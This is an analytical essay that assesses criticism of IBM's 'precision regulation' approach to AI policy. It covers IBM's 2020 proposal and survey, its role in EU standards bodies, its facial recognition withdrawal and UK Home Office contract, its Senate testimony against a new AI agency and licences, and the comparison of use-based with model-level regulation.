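# Criticism of IBM's "Precision Regulation" Approach to AI Policy

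## What IBM proposed and what its critics object to

Precision regulation is IBM's name for an approach to AI policy in which governments regulate particular risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself, and address the rules to the companies best placed to prevent each harm. IBM, an American company that sells software, cloud services and consulting mainly to other businesses, has promoted the idea for AI since 2019, when *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition* applied it to face-matching software. Liam Benham of IBM spoke of "a regulatory scalpel, not a sledgehammer" in an interview with the advisory firm Brunswick Group.

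The approach is a form of use-based regulation, in which a company's duties depend on what an AI system does. A bank that screens loan applications with AI would have heavy duties, because a wrong answer can keep someone from getting a home. A streaming service that recommends films would have almost none, even if it ran the same underlying model. The main alternative is model-level regulation, which puts duties on whoever builds an AI model, regardless of how customers use it. Much of the argument about IBM's proposal concerns how responsible model builders should be for harms that arise only when customers use their models.

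### The 2020 paper

IBM published the full proposal, *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, on 21 January 2020, the day before its chief executive, Ginni Rometty, hosted a panel on AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc, who wrote it, directed the IBM Policy Lab, a policy forum that IBM had quietly opened the previous November, according to VentureBeat. Hagemann had become known for his work at Washington think tanks on "soft law", meaning standards and codes that guide companies without binding them. Leclerc led IBM's EU affairs team.

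Hagemann and Leclerc distinguished companies by what they do at different stages of an AI system's life. Providers "contribute research, the creation of tooling, and APIs" (an API is an interface through which one program uses another). Owners, at a later stage, "train, manage, and control, operate, or own" the models that go into commercial use. Hagemann and Leclerc did not define the two groups more tightly than that, and they allowed that one company could be both.

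IBM's terms "owner" and "provider" can mislead readers who know current law. Under the EU AI Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or model and places it on the market. In the 2020 paper, a company that trains a model for commercial use is an owner, and if it also sells access through an API, it is presumably a provider too. IBM later changed its usage in comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which paired "developers/providers" with "deployers/owners" and cited the 2020 paper for the distinction. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system, such as the bank with its loan applications, so under the later usage a company that trains a model is a provider.

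Hagemann and Leclerc asked five things of companies:

| Requirement | What a company would do | Who carries it |
|---|---|---|
| Lead AI ethics official | Name a person who answers for internal rules and oversees risk assessments | Providers and owners |
| Different rules for different risks | Make a first assessment of possible harm; for high-risk uses make a detailed one, open to audit, and keep it for a minimum period | Providers and owners |
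| Disclosure | Make the purpose of the system clear, in proportion to the risk, without revealing source code or trade secrets | Companies that create, distribute or commercialise AI |
| Explanation | Keep audit trails for input and training data; make sure the system can explain decisions that matter to individuals | Organisations generally; owners and operators also supply documentation |
| Testing for bias | Test for fairness, robustness and security before sale or deployment and again afterwards | All organisations in the development chain; owners also monitor the system and keep its use within existing law |

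The 2020 paper would have placed more of these duties on owners than on providers. But a company that supplied only tools would still have had to appoint an official, assess risks and test its product, so the paper does not support the accusation that IBM wanted to exempt developers altogether.

IBM's proposal is more open to criticism on enforcement. Hagemann and Leclerc named no regulator and no penalty. They wrote that testing for bias could come about without "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements" if companies followed agreed definitions, best practices and global standards. Governments would rely on co-regulation, in which public bodies and companies work out the rules together. The paper gave NIST and CENELEC, one of Europe's private standards organisations, as examples of where this could happen. To encourage companies to take part, governments could offer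 liability safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal claims if it certifies that it meets a recognised standard. Laws against discrimination would still apply to automated decisions as they do to human ones.

Much of this "regulation" is therefore voluntary. A safe harbour gives companies a real incentive to meet a standard, but it does so by protecting them from claims that injured people might otherwise have brought. Whether the public benefits depends on how demanding the standard is and who writes it.

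### The turn towards deployers

By 2023 attention had moved to general-purpose AI models, then usually called foundation models, which companies can adapt to many tasks. Christina Montgomery, Francesca Rossi and Joshua New set out IBM's advice in *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, which introduced a May 2023 white paper. They wrote that the best response to concerns about these models was a risk-based policy framework "appropriately focused on the deployers of AI systems". They asked policymakers to promote transparency, use flexible approaches, distinguish between business models and study emerging risks. Montgomery (2023) also recommended precision regulation to a US Senate committee that month.

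In 2020 Hagemann and Leclerc wrote that all organisations involved in developing an AI system share some responsibility for making it fair and secure. IBM's emphasis later shifted towards deployers. This did not quite exempt everyone else, because a transparency requirement can also apply to the builder of a model.

IBM had a serious reason for focusing on how AI is used. In its comments to NIST, it argued that many of the most significant risks depend on the use, and that some appear so late that developers have difficulty managing them at an early stage. Whoever trains a language model may not know whether a customer will use it to rank job applicants or draft recipes. But foundation models also have faults that persist in every use. Montgomery and her colleagues conceded that such models can pose new risks and amplify old ones, and gave as an example the tendency to produce plausible falsehoods.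 Hagemann and Leclerc's own test assigns responsibility to whoever has better control over preventing the harm. Under that test, the model's developer seems to be responsible for a fault that came from the training data.

Which side looks stronger also depends on the harm one has in mind. A working group of the US National AI Advisory Committee pointed out in *Rationales, Mechanisms, and Challenges to Regulating AI* that people who worry mainly about AI as a threat to humanity's survival might aim rules at foundation models, while people who want to address existing harms could regulate uses.

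### The survey

IBM backed the 2020 paper with a poll. According to a box on its first page, 62% of Americans and 70% of Europeans prefer "a precision regulation approach for technology", and fewer than one in ten in either region support "broad regulation". The figures come from Morning Consult's *Technology Regulation, Climate Change, and AI* (2020), an online survey that the polling company ran for IBM from 8 to 13 January 2020, with 3,259 responses from the United States and six European countries.

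Morning Consult asked people which of two descriptions was closest to their own view. It described precision regulation as "an approach that carefully targets policy to address harmful uses of technology" and broad regulation as "an approach that bans the use of the entire technology". The box in IBM's paper omits the second description. Respondents who wanted licences for powerful models, or a new regulator, had no option that matched their view, and the question was about technology in general, with no mention of AI. Even with the choice framed this way, 31% of Americans and 21% of Europeans said they did not know or were not sure.

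Very few respondents wanted to ban an entire technology, whichever one they had in mind. Nobody asked whether they preferred use-based rules to model-level rules, so their answers can't show that the public does.

Other questions in the same survey are more informative. Sixty percent of Americans and 70% of Europeans supported regulating AI, and 65% and 74% supported testing AI systems for fairness, bias and security before and after sale or deployment. When Morning Consult asked about disclosure duties for "any company creating, distributing, or commercializing" AI, 64% and 72% were in favour. Those duties apply to makers as well as users, which fits the 2020 paper rather better than the 2023 guidance.

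### The charges, and whom they are aimed at

Critics make three objections to precision regulation. They argue that it places duties on the wrong companies, because a bank or hospital that buys an AI system has to answer for faults that only the system's maker can find and fix. They also argue that it takes away governments' strongest tools, because rules written for individual uses leave out bans on a technology and licensing, which would require companies to get official permission before building or releasing certain models. Finally, they object that IBM sells AI and benefits from rules it has helped write.

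Some of the best evidence for the last of these comes from IBM itself. In *The next frontier in tech policy*, a Bloomberg report on the launch, Brody and Carville (2020) described the aim as a consensus on rules that might be stricter than industry would produce alone but "less stringent than what governments might impose on their own". Chris Padilla, IBM's vice president for government and regulatory affairs, told the reporters that if companies refused all rules or waited, governments would be more likely to react to some event with "prescriptive, top-down regulation". He added that meeting the standards could become a selling point and perhaps lower a company's legal liability. Brody and Carville also noted that IBM's October 2019 earnings report had shown a fifth consecutive quarter of falling sales, and that the company had staked its future on newer technologies such as AI and cloud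 services.

IBM's commercial motive is hardly in dispute, but it is weaker evidence against the proposal than critics sometimes suppose, since a company can profit from a sound rule. IBM's interests are also mixed, because its customers are largely deployers and would bear the duties placed on deployers. The change in IBM's tone since 2020 is more awkward for the company. Hagemann and Leclerc wrote that year that it was "past time to move from principles to policy", but IBM (2025) recommended "a permissive regulatory regime" in a submission to the Trump administration.

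Much of the criticism relevant to IBM does not mention the company. In a typical example, researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and other organizations argued in a policy brief, with 57 other signatories, that the EU AI Act should not exempt the original developers of general-purpose AI. They were criticizing a European Commission draft. The Mozilla Foundation's announcement of the brief, *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, gives ChatGPT, DALL-E 2 and Bard as examples, none of which is an IBM product. If the researchers' argument is right, it also counts against IBM's 2023 guidance, but it is not evidence of what IBM did or wanted.

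The industry's shared position is also less uniform than it sounds. IBM belongs to BSA, the Software Alliance, a trade group whose other members include Microsoft and OpenAI, according to ABC News in *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Leclerc chaired one of BSA's regional policy committees. BSA has told US officials that developers and deployers should both have obligations tailored to their roles, which is close to what Hagemann and Leclerc wrote in 2020. Critics who attribute a deployers-only policy to "industry" will therefore sometimes be wrong about some companies.

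Little criticism names IBM, and most of what does concerns its lobbying. Academic work that directly addresses the 2020 paper is very hard to find. A 2024 article in the AI newsletter Transformer, *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, called the AI Alliance, an industry group that IBM helped found, "little more than a lobbying operation" and accused Padilla of "fearmongering" about regulatory over-reach. The writer, a self-described member of the AI safety community, cited advertising and event sponsorship as evidence and did not discuss precision regulation. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reported the same year that IBM and Meta were leading a loosely coordinated campaign in Washington. This reporting concerns IBM's influence and does not settle whether its proposal is good.

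### IBM in the standards bodies

The most detailed criticism of IBM by name concerns the 2020 proposal's reliance on standards bodies, the part that drew the least attention at the time. The EU AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk uses and leaves much of the technical detail to "harmonised standards". A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law. The European Commission asked CENELEC, the body Hagemann and Leclerc had suggested, and its sister organisation CEN to write them.

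Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by a Brussels group that monitors corporate lobbying, lists IBM among the companies it accuses of creating "permissive, light-weight standards". Its researchers identified 143 people on the joint committee, known as JTC21, and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. Four currently represented IBM, the same number as Microsoft, and six more had previously spent a long time at IBM. People from IBM also sat on the French and British national committees that feed into JTC21. European committees often look to international standards for a first draft. The researchers found seven international AI standards with a named editor, of which an IBM employee had edited one and Microsoft employees two.

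Such numbers show access. Establishing regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain, would require knowing what IBM's people argued for and whether they got it. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes no particular proposal or vote to them. Four people out of 143 is under 3%. The count rests mainly on LinkedIn profiles, and Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that it could not confirm every membership.

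In an interview for the report, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who long took part in standard-setting, explained how companies can shape a standard. Drafting often starts from an empty page, so companies that already have an internal policy can set the frame, and the closer the standard comes to that policy, the easier it is for them to comply. According to an unnamed committee member, large US technology companies pressed JTC21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, which a Microsoft employee had edited. The European Commission confirmed in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory* (2025) that this standard does not fit the AI Act, because it deals with risk to the organisation, while the Act deals with risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. Nobody in the report links IBM to that push, but it illustrates a risk of letting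 a committee of this make-up supply the content of a law, and the 2020 paper proposed such an arrangement without any safeguard against that risk.

The Commission defends the arrangement. In the same reply, it called the industry majority a "functional feature" of highly technical standards and said the full membership exceeds 200 experts, with clearly more from civil society than in other areas of product safety. It also assesses each standard before giving it legal effect, and member states and the European Parliament can object. Corporate Europe Observatory then complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (2025), published by the Law Society of Ireland, reports that she opened an inquiry that September. The inquiry concerns the Commission's handling of the process, not the conduct of IBM or any other company.

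## Facial recognition and the case for limiting uses instead of banning the technology

IBM first argued for precision regulation of AI during a dispute over banning facial recognition. In 2019 San Francisco stopped its own agencies from using the technology, and other cities and states were considering restrictions. Axios' *IBM calls for regulation to avoid facial recognition bans* cited a poll showing that support among Americans had fallen from nearly half to two-fifths in a year. IBM responded on 5 November 2019 with a white paper by Christina Montgomery, then its chief privacy officer, and Ryan Hagemann.

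Montgomery and Hagemann argued that the term "facial recognition" covers three kinds of system:

- **Face detection** finds a face in an image without establishing whose it is. A city could use it to count pedestrians or estimate the size of a crowd.
- **Facial authentication** compares a face with one stored profile, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Engineers call this one-to-one matching.
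- **Face matching** compares a face with a database of many people, so it can pick a person out of a crowd. Police use this one-to-many matching to look for suspects and missing children.

Most fears about facial recognition concern one-to-many systems, and a law that treated all three kinds of system alike would burden phone makers for little benefit. But a system can be intrusive without identifying anyone. Montgomery and Hagemann mentioned shop signs that detect a passer-by's age, gender or expression to choose an advertisement, and they wanted shops to give clear notice of these signs.

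Montgomery and Hagemann wrote that two uses, mass surveillance and racial profiling, "must be off-limits", and that companies should be held accountable for supplying face matching to governments known for human rights abuses. They proposed three measures. Organisations would need a person's consent before using their face to confirm their identity, the government would control exports of the technology, and police would regularly publish reports on their use of it and have people check its results at suitable points. But none of these measures would have made mass surveillance by an American police force illegal.

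Their case against the city bans was also weaker than it first appears. They warned that bans could slow airport boarding or the identification of disaster victims, yet they described the bans as applying to government use. A rule that bars city agencies from face matching but leaves private phones alone already singles out a particular kind of user, as IBM was asking lawmakers to do. The underlying disagreement was about whether police should have face matching at all.

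### The case for a ban

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of 44 digital rights organisations, wanted the EU to ban biometric mass surveillance, including facial recognition in public places. Biometric data are measurements of the body or behaviour, such as a person's face, voice or walk. In *IBM's facial recognition*, EDRi argued that constant tracking turns public spaces into "perpetual police line-ups" and threatens free expression and assembly. It cited press reports that authorities had used facial recognition against democracy activists in Hong Kong and against Americans protesting the death of Freddie Gray in police custody. In a later letter on the planned AI law, EDRi (2021) objected to systems that process data collected indiscriminately from people in public.

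If the harm lies in scanning everyone, IBM's safeguards don't do much about it. People crossing a square can't usefully give or refuse consent, and a police report published months later doesn't help anyone who stayed away from a protest to avoid being scanned. EDRi also complained that European governments had not given data protection authorities the resources to hold companies to account. Regulators need those resources to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones, whereas a ban is easier to enforce.

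Matt Cagle of the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California told Axios that IBM's plan would "clear the way for the deployment of this authoritarian technology". Axios wrote that IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, which all wanted federal rules instead of bans, "stand to gain from keeping the market open". It also cited a BuzzFeed News report that IBM had marketed facial recognition in the United Arab Emirates. IBM replied that the product could not identify individuals.

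### IBM's withdrawal in 2020

Seven months after the white paper, IBM left the market it had defended. On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, IBM's new chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that the company "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". Bernoff reproduced the letter in *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*. Krishna asked for a national dialogue on "whether and how" police should use facial recognition, whereas Montgomery and Hagemann had taken police use for granted.

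Meyer's *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (2020) called IBM's exit from facial recognition the boldest such step yet by a large technology company. Within days, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft stopped sales to US police until Congress passed a law. The Nation Thailand's *IBM's decision to abandon facial recognition technology fueled by years of debate* (2020) quoted a person familiar with the matter as saying the decision followed more than two years of criticism. In 2018, researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had found that systems from IBM and two other companies made more mistakes on women and people of colour than on white men.

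IBM probably lost little by discontinuing its facial recognition business. Morningstar analyst Julie Bhusal Sharma expected little financial effect, and IBM kept its one-to-one authentication technology. It would also keep supporting existing facial recognition clients, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

Privacy International's *IBM (not) ending facial recognition* dismissed the announcement as a "PR stunt". The London campaign group suspected that the words "general purpose" left IBM free to sell customised systems. It also listed other IBM products, including a system that classified high-risk offenders for police in Atlanta and one that looked for Medicaid fraud in North Carolina. Eva Blum-Dumontet of Privacy International said that IBM had promoted "smart cities" in which police processed data from cameras and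 sensors. The Law Society of Ireland's *IBM pledge to shelve facial-rec tech over bias concerns* (2020) reported that she found it "very cynical" for the company now to ask for a dialogue.

Most of these examples do not involve facial recognition, so they do not show that IBM broke its word. But they are hard to reconcile with IBM's own principle that rules should depend on how a technology is used. Under that principle, IBM might have limited what it sold to police for surveillance, whatever the technology. Instead, it gave up one product line, which it defined loosely. Amazon's restriction was easier to check because it named both a feature of the software and a class of customer.

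### EDRi's questions

EDRi at first welcomed the withdrawal. In its *Open Letter* (2020), sent on 25 June, it told Krishna that it hoped to hold IBM up as an example to other companies. It asked which contracts IBM would cancel, what "general purpose" meant, and whether IBM would resell other companies' software. It also asked whether the commitment covered border police and intelligence services, and whether it applied outside the United States.

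IBM's chief privacy officer sent a one-page reply on 8 July. By EDRi's account, it repeated the general commitment, described IBM's part in various AI ethics initiatives and answered none of EDRi's questions. EDRi concluded that IBM cared about public relations and not fundamental rights. A vague letter does not prove this, since companies have many reasons not to discuss contracts. But without answers, outsiders could not tell which future sales would break the commitment.

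### Export controls

After its withdrawal, IBM made a specific request to government. The US Commerce Department had asked in July 2020 whether exporters of facial recognition should need a licence. According to Shepardson (2020), in *IBM Says U.S. Should Adopt New Export Controls on Facial Recognition Systems*, IBM replied in September that the department should restrict sales of one-to-many systems to repressive governments, but not restrict systems used for unlocking phones or boarding flights.

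Ventas de Seguridad's *IBM Calls for Regulation to Control Exports of Facial Recognition Technology* describes specific restrictions proposed by Christopher Padilla of IBM. He called for export controls on the matching software and the high-resolution cameras that feed it. He also wanted to limit some governments' access to large-scale computing components, and to restrict online collections of face images that developers could use for training when the people pictured might not have consented. The rules would be strictest for countries with poor human rights records, and the United States would coordinate with allies so that buyers could not go elsewhere.

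This request is the best evidence that IBM was serious when it talked about risky uses and users. IBM was asking the government to require permission for certain sales, and to limit what goes into a technology as well as how it is used. IBM gave up less by asking than it would have a year earlier, because it had stopped selling such products, and the request did nothing for people under surveillance in the United States. In July 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar licence requirement for exports of systems designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Proposes New Rule on Facial Recognition Systems* (2024). FR Tracker, a website that follows federal rules, still listed it as a proposal in February 2026.

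### The British contract

In 2023 IBM signed a contract that its critics regard as a return to the facial recognition market. Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, an investigation with The Verge, reported that the company would develop a national biometrics platform for the Home Office, the British ministry for policing and immigration. The Home Office's award notice (2023) confirms the contract, which IBM's British subsidiary won on 28 June 2023 for an initial five years. The notice put the value at £65.7 million, which the government later corrected to £54.7 million, according to Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear*.

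The Home Office divided the project into five stages. The first two concern fingerprints. The third puts a face-matching algorithm on the platform for immigration work and also prepares for police use. The fourth adds other collections, including the passport office's, and the fifth is facial matching for law enforcement.

Imtiaz Mufti, an IBM spokesman, told Wilding that the contract was consistent with the 2020 commitment. He said the platform helped officials identify suspects against a database of fingerprints and photographs and was "not used in mass surveillance". It could not take in video, which a system typically needs to find a face in a crowd. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International replied that one-to-many facial recognition is never compatible with human rights law.

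On a literal reading, IBM may be right. The Home Office described a platform that hosts matching software and did not name the maker of the face algorithm, so this may not be "IBM facial recognition". But the platform does one-to-many matching, which IBM had described in September 2020 as the type "most likely to be used for mass surveillance". The contract also involves border officials, a country outside the United States and possibly another company's software, all of which EDRi had asked about in 2020. It does not clearly break IBM's promise, mainly because IBM never specified what the promise covered.

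Mufti's point about video has some merit, because searching a database for one suspect is less sweeping than scanning every passer-by, though how much less depends on who is in the database. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, reports that police made 252,798 of these retrospective searches in 2024. It adds that police forces had also searched the passport database, which holds images of more than 45 million people, almost none of whom are suspected of a crime. POST does not connect those searches with IBM.

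### The European prohibition and the British alternative

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited police from using real-time remote biometric identification (systems that identify people at a distance as they pass) in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. According to SAIG's *Artikel 5 verboden AI praktijken*, police may use these systems to search for missing people and victims of serious crimes, to prevent a specific and serious threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find people suspected of certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

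The Act also bans companies and public bodies from building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, and it bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It classifies other remote identification as high-risk, which would probably include a service that searches stored photographs after a crime. The duties for these high-risk uses do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

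Much of this is close in form to what IBM recommended. The law limits what police may do but still lets companies put real-time systems on the market, as WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) points out. It goes further than the 2019 white paper, however, which would have let police keep using facial recognition as long as they published reports and had people check the results. Campaigners deserve some of the credit. The final Act contains more prohibitions than the Commission first proposed, and *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) says EDRi and similar groups played an important role in protecting fundamental rights. They did not get the comprehensive ban they wanted, and the exceptions leave police considerable room to use the technology.

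Britain has limited facial recognition without banning it, and so far this has not worked well. Montgomery and Hagemann cited Britain in 2019 as an example of precision regulation because the Information Commissioner, who oversees data protection, had called for a binding code on live facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached privacy rights and equality law, and the force paused its use of the technology but later resumed it. But Parliament passed no law specific to facial recognition. Police cameras scanned 4.6 million faces in England and Wales in 2024, and POST reports that 13 of the 43 forces were using live systems by March 2026.

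A ban would have taken away a tool that police have used to make arrests. POST reports that London's Metropolitan Police flagged 2,077 possible matches in 2024–25, that 2,067 of them were correct, and that the matches led to 962 arrests. The record on retrospective searches is worse. Tests in 2025 found that a commonly used algorithm produced more false matches for Black and Asian faces, and the technology contributed to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. Krishna had asked for audited bias tests in 2020. If British law had made them a condition of use, they could have caught this fault earlier.

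The government has now promised such a requirement. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, ministers announced a specific law, independent testing for bias, a new legal code and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. They had already paid to triple the number of live facial recognition vans.

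## IBM's opposition to a US AI agency and to licences

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on how to regulate AI. Christina Montgomery testified for IBM, alongside Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had long criticised AI systems of the time as unreliable. Altman and Marcus both asked for a new government agency. Montgomery resisted this, though less firmly than her best-known answer suggests.

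### Montgomery before the Senate

Montgomery asked Congress to regulate the deployment of AI in specific uses rather than the technology itself, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Under her proposal, the strictest rules would apply to the uses with the greatest risks, and the government would define those uses. Consumers would know when they were dealing with an AI system and whether they could reach a person instead. Companies would assess the impact of their high-risk systems, including testing for bias, and attest that they had done so. When Senator Richard Durbin asked why a large company was pleading for regulation, she said the right place to regulate AI was "the point at which technology meets society".

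Her written statement, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* (2023), defended this by comparing AI to a wrench. People can use a wrench to assemble a desk or an aeroplane, and the rules for those products do not depend mainly on the wrench. An AI model is arguably more like an engine, which stays inside the finished product and can fail there. Aviation regulators certify engines separately from aircraft. Montgomery seems to have accepted part of this point. The same statement asked Congress to make developers disclose how they built a model, how it performs and what data they trained it on, which are duties that would apply however customers used the model.

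Altman suggested licences and tests for the development and release of models above a certain level of capability. He wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences, and independent experts to audit compliance. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold should be, Altman said the amount of computing used for a model would be the easiest measure, but he would prefer to look at abilities, such as changing people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Marcus wanted a cabinet-level body because he thought the risks were too many and too technical for existing agencies to handle separately. He also wanted a safety review, like the one for new medicines, before a company offered a product to 100 million people.

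Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and asked the witnesses whether AI needed an agency like the one that issues those licences. Altman and Marcus agreed at once. Montgomery said she would "have some nuances" and wanted to build on existing regulators. Graham asked again whether there should be an agency, and she replied, "I don't think so." He then asked whether companies should need a licence to produce AI tools. "Some of them, potentially, yes," she said, and started to explain that Congress first had to define the risks, but Graham moved on.

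She conceded more later in the morning. She told Senator Chris Coons that she did not want to delay action on present risks when regulators already had powers to use. Coons objected that those regulators lacked money and legal authority, and she agreed. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble agency to monitor AI, she said, "Oh, absolutely. Yes." Asked whether Congress should work out what kind of agency that would be, she also said yes, and spoke of giving it the skills and resources to regulate uses and understand emerging risks. Yet when Senator Peter Welch counted only two of the three witnesses in favour of an agency, she did not correct him.

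It is unfair to cite the hearing as proof that IBM ruled out an agency or licences altogether, because Montgomery was vague and agreed with most of the senators who pressed her.

Senator Mazie Hirono raised the best objection to Montgomery's approach. She noted that a person can ask the same AI tool for a joke or for material to commit election fraud, and she doubted that Congress could deal with this by looking only at uses. Hirono was out of time, and Montgomery did not reply. Use-based regulation works well when the deployer is a company with a settled purpose, such as a bank that screens loans, but each user of a public chatbot chooses its purpose. The company that runs the chatbot is often also its maker, and requiring it to guard against every dangerous purpose would come close to regulating the model.

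### "Every agency an AI agency"

Montgomery set out her case against a new regulator a week later in *Why a single AI regulator just won’t work*, published in The Hill. She wrote that an AI agency would lack the Federal Railroad Administration's understanding of railways. She also argued that a new body would take years to set up, compete for scarce funds and add to existing overlaps. She proposed that Congress instead make "every agency an AI agency", with road safety officials handling self-driving cars, for example. An AI Center of Competence would advise the agencies but not regulate anyone.

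Her argument is persuasive for cars and trains, but less so for a general-purpose model that companies in a dozen industries use at once. If the model has a fault from its training, each agency would have to find it separately, and none would have the job of making the developer fix it. Montgomery's advisory centre suggests she saw the need for central expertise, but the centre would have had no power over the companies that build models. Her worry about funding also applies to her own plan, since Congress would have to pay for AI specialists at many agencies instead of one. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had warned that companies would "run circles around" any agency without money and scientific expertise.

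Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, took a harder line than Montgomery had before the Senate. In an article on AI regulation, he opposed any licensing of AI. He argued that licences would raise costs, hold back small companies and open-source developers, and entrench a few large companies, which he called "a form of regulatory capture". He compared AI models to computer chips, writing that the United States has never licensed the invention of a chip and instead regulates when, where and how people use chips.

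Krishna's comparison explains how IBM could oppose licences for building AI after asking for export controls on face-matching systems in 2020. But controls on where a product goes work only if someone can check the buyer. That is possible with chips, which a company has to ship, but anyone can copy an open model once its maker has published it. For the open models that Krishna wanted to protect, the last practical time for a check may be before release.

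How much a licence would harm small developers depends on the threshold for requiring one. Altman told the senators that he did not want to stop start-ups, researchers or less capable open-source models, and that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Krishna's objection is much stronger against a broad licensing regime than against one limited to those leading companies.

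### Liability and the right to sue

At the hearing Montgomery said IBM favoured holding AI companies liable under a standard of reasonable care, which makes a company answerable for harm if it failed to take sensible precautions. IBM had been recommending that standard as a reform of Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from many claims over what their users post. Krishna called the law a cautionary tale and did not want AI companies to have similar protection. He wrote that both creators and deployers should be accountable, and gave the example of a developer whose financial algorithm promotes fraud. His position is evidence against the criticism that IBM wanted deployers alone to pay for harm.

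It is less clear how an injured person would enforce that accountability. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a private right of action, which would let people harmed by AI sue the company themselves. Blumenthal told Montgomery that a duty of care fitted that idea, and she answered, "Yes, that's exactly right." Less than three weeks later, in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023), she recommended enforcement by expert agencies "rather than through a private right of action". She may have meant at the hearing to endorse only the duty of care, and the written answer is presumably IBM's more considered position.

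Montgomery also wrote that AI needed no new liability framework because judges could deal with most questions under existing common law, the rules that courts have built up case by case. In the same document, she asked for a federal law that would override state laws on similar matters. These two positions could conflict, because the common law of negligence in the United States is mostly state law. Unless Congress worded the override narrowly, it might block some of the lawsuits she was relying on.

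### IBM's interests and those of its rivals

In The Hill, Montgomery denied that her reasons had anything to do with "corporate self-interest", but IBM had interests at stake. Its AI business had more than $4 billion in annual recurring revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to *In The Age Of AI, 'Who Do You Want To Trust?'* (Millward, 2026). Many of its AI customers are banks and insurers that already answer to specialist regulators. IBM also builds its own models, called Granite, and promotes open-source AI, which a costly licence could discourage.

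Duties on deployers would make AI more expensive for IBM's customers, some of whom might buy less of it. They would also give those customers a reason to buy software that documents and monitors AI systems, which IBM sells. In October 2026, IBM (2026) announced tools that show a company who owns each of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), what the agent can access and what it has done. SiliconANGLE's *Arvind Krishna AMA at IBM Think 2026* (2026) reported that Krishna expects AI models to become interchangeable and the value to move to the software that governs and connects them. If he is right, IBM stands to earn more from governing models than from making them.

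In a survey by IBM (2026), two-thirds of technology chiefs said they had to answer for AI systems they did not fully control. This gives some support to critics who fear that the law will put deployers in the same position. The evidence is only suggestive, because the respondents were describing responsibility within their companies, and they may lack control because colleagues adopt AI without asking. IBM also has a reason to publicise the problem, since it sells products that address it.

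IBM pursued its interest in open models through the AI Alliance, which it launched with Meta in December 2023. The founding members included chipmakers, universities and research institutes, but not OpenAI, Google or Microsoft. A group that wants developers to publish their models has an obvious reason to oppose licences for releasing them. Its public argument is that outsiders can inspect an open model and small companies can build on it without a large supplier's permission.

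Companies that supported licences had interests at stake too. Later in May 2023, Microsoft published *Governing AI*, a policy paper that supported licences for the most capable models, as OpenAI had. Free-market critics called licensing a barrier that would protect incumbents, and Altman acknowledged at the hearing that a company like OpenAI could handle a regulatory burden that a smaller one couldn't. Marcus, who wanted an agency, listed regulatory capture among its dangers.

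IBM and OpenAI therefore each backed the rules that were likely to suit their own business. "Industry-friendly" could describe either position, so the case for or against licences has to rest on whether they would prevent harm. The two companies' interests have since overlapped more. In June, IBM announced a security service that uses OpenAI's models to find weaknesses in software (IBM, 2026).

### Harm before anyone uses the model

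In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan compared use-based and model-level rules for the most advanced AI and found serious faults in both. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office under Trump.

Their example of model-level regulation is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was almost certainly below the threshold but could outperform many leading models in coding and mathematics. Newer models do more of their computing when they answer a question, so the amount used in training has become a worse guide to what they can do.

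Ball and Ramakrishnan chose HB 1709 as their example of use-based regulation. This Texas bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments whenever AI materially affected someone's access to a job, loan or similar opportunity. They argued that an employer might have had to write an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. IBM had presented use-based rules as a way to limit risk without hindering innovation, but the Texas bill suggests that such rules can burden far more companies than a law aimed at a handful of developers. IBM could fairly reply that it asked for a clear list of high-risk uses, which might have avoided the problem.

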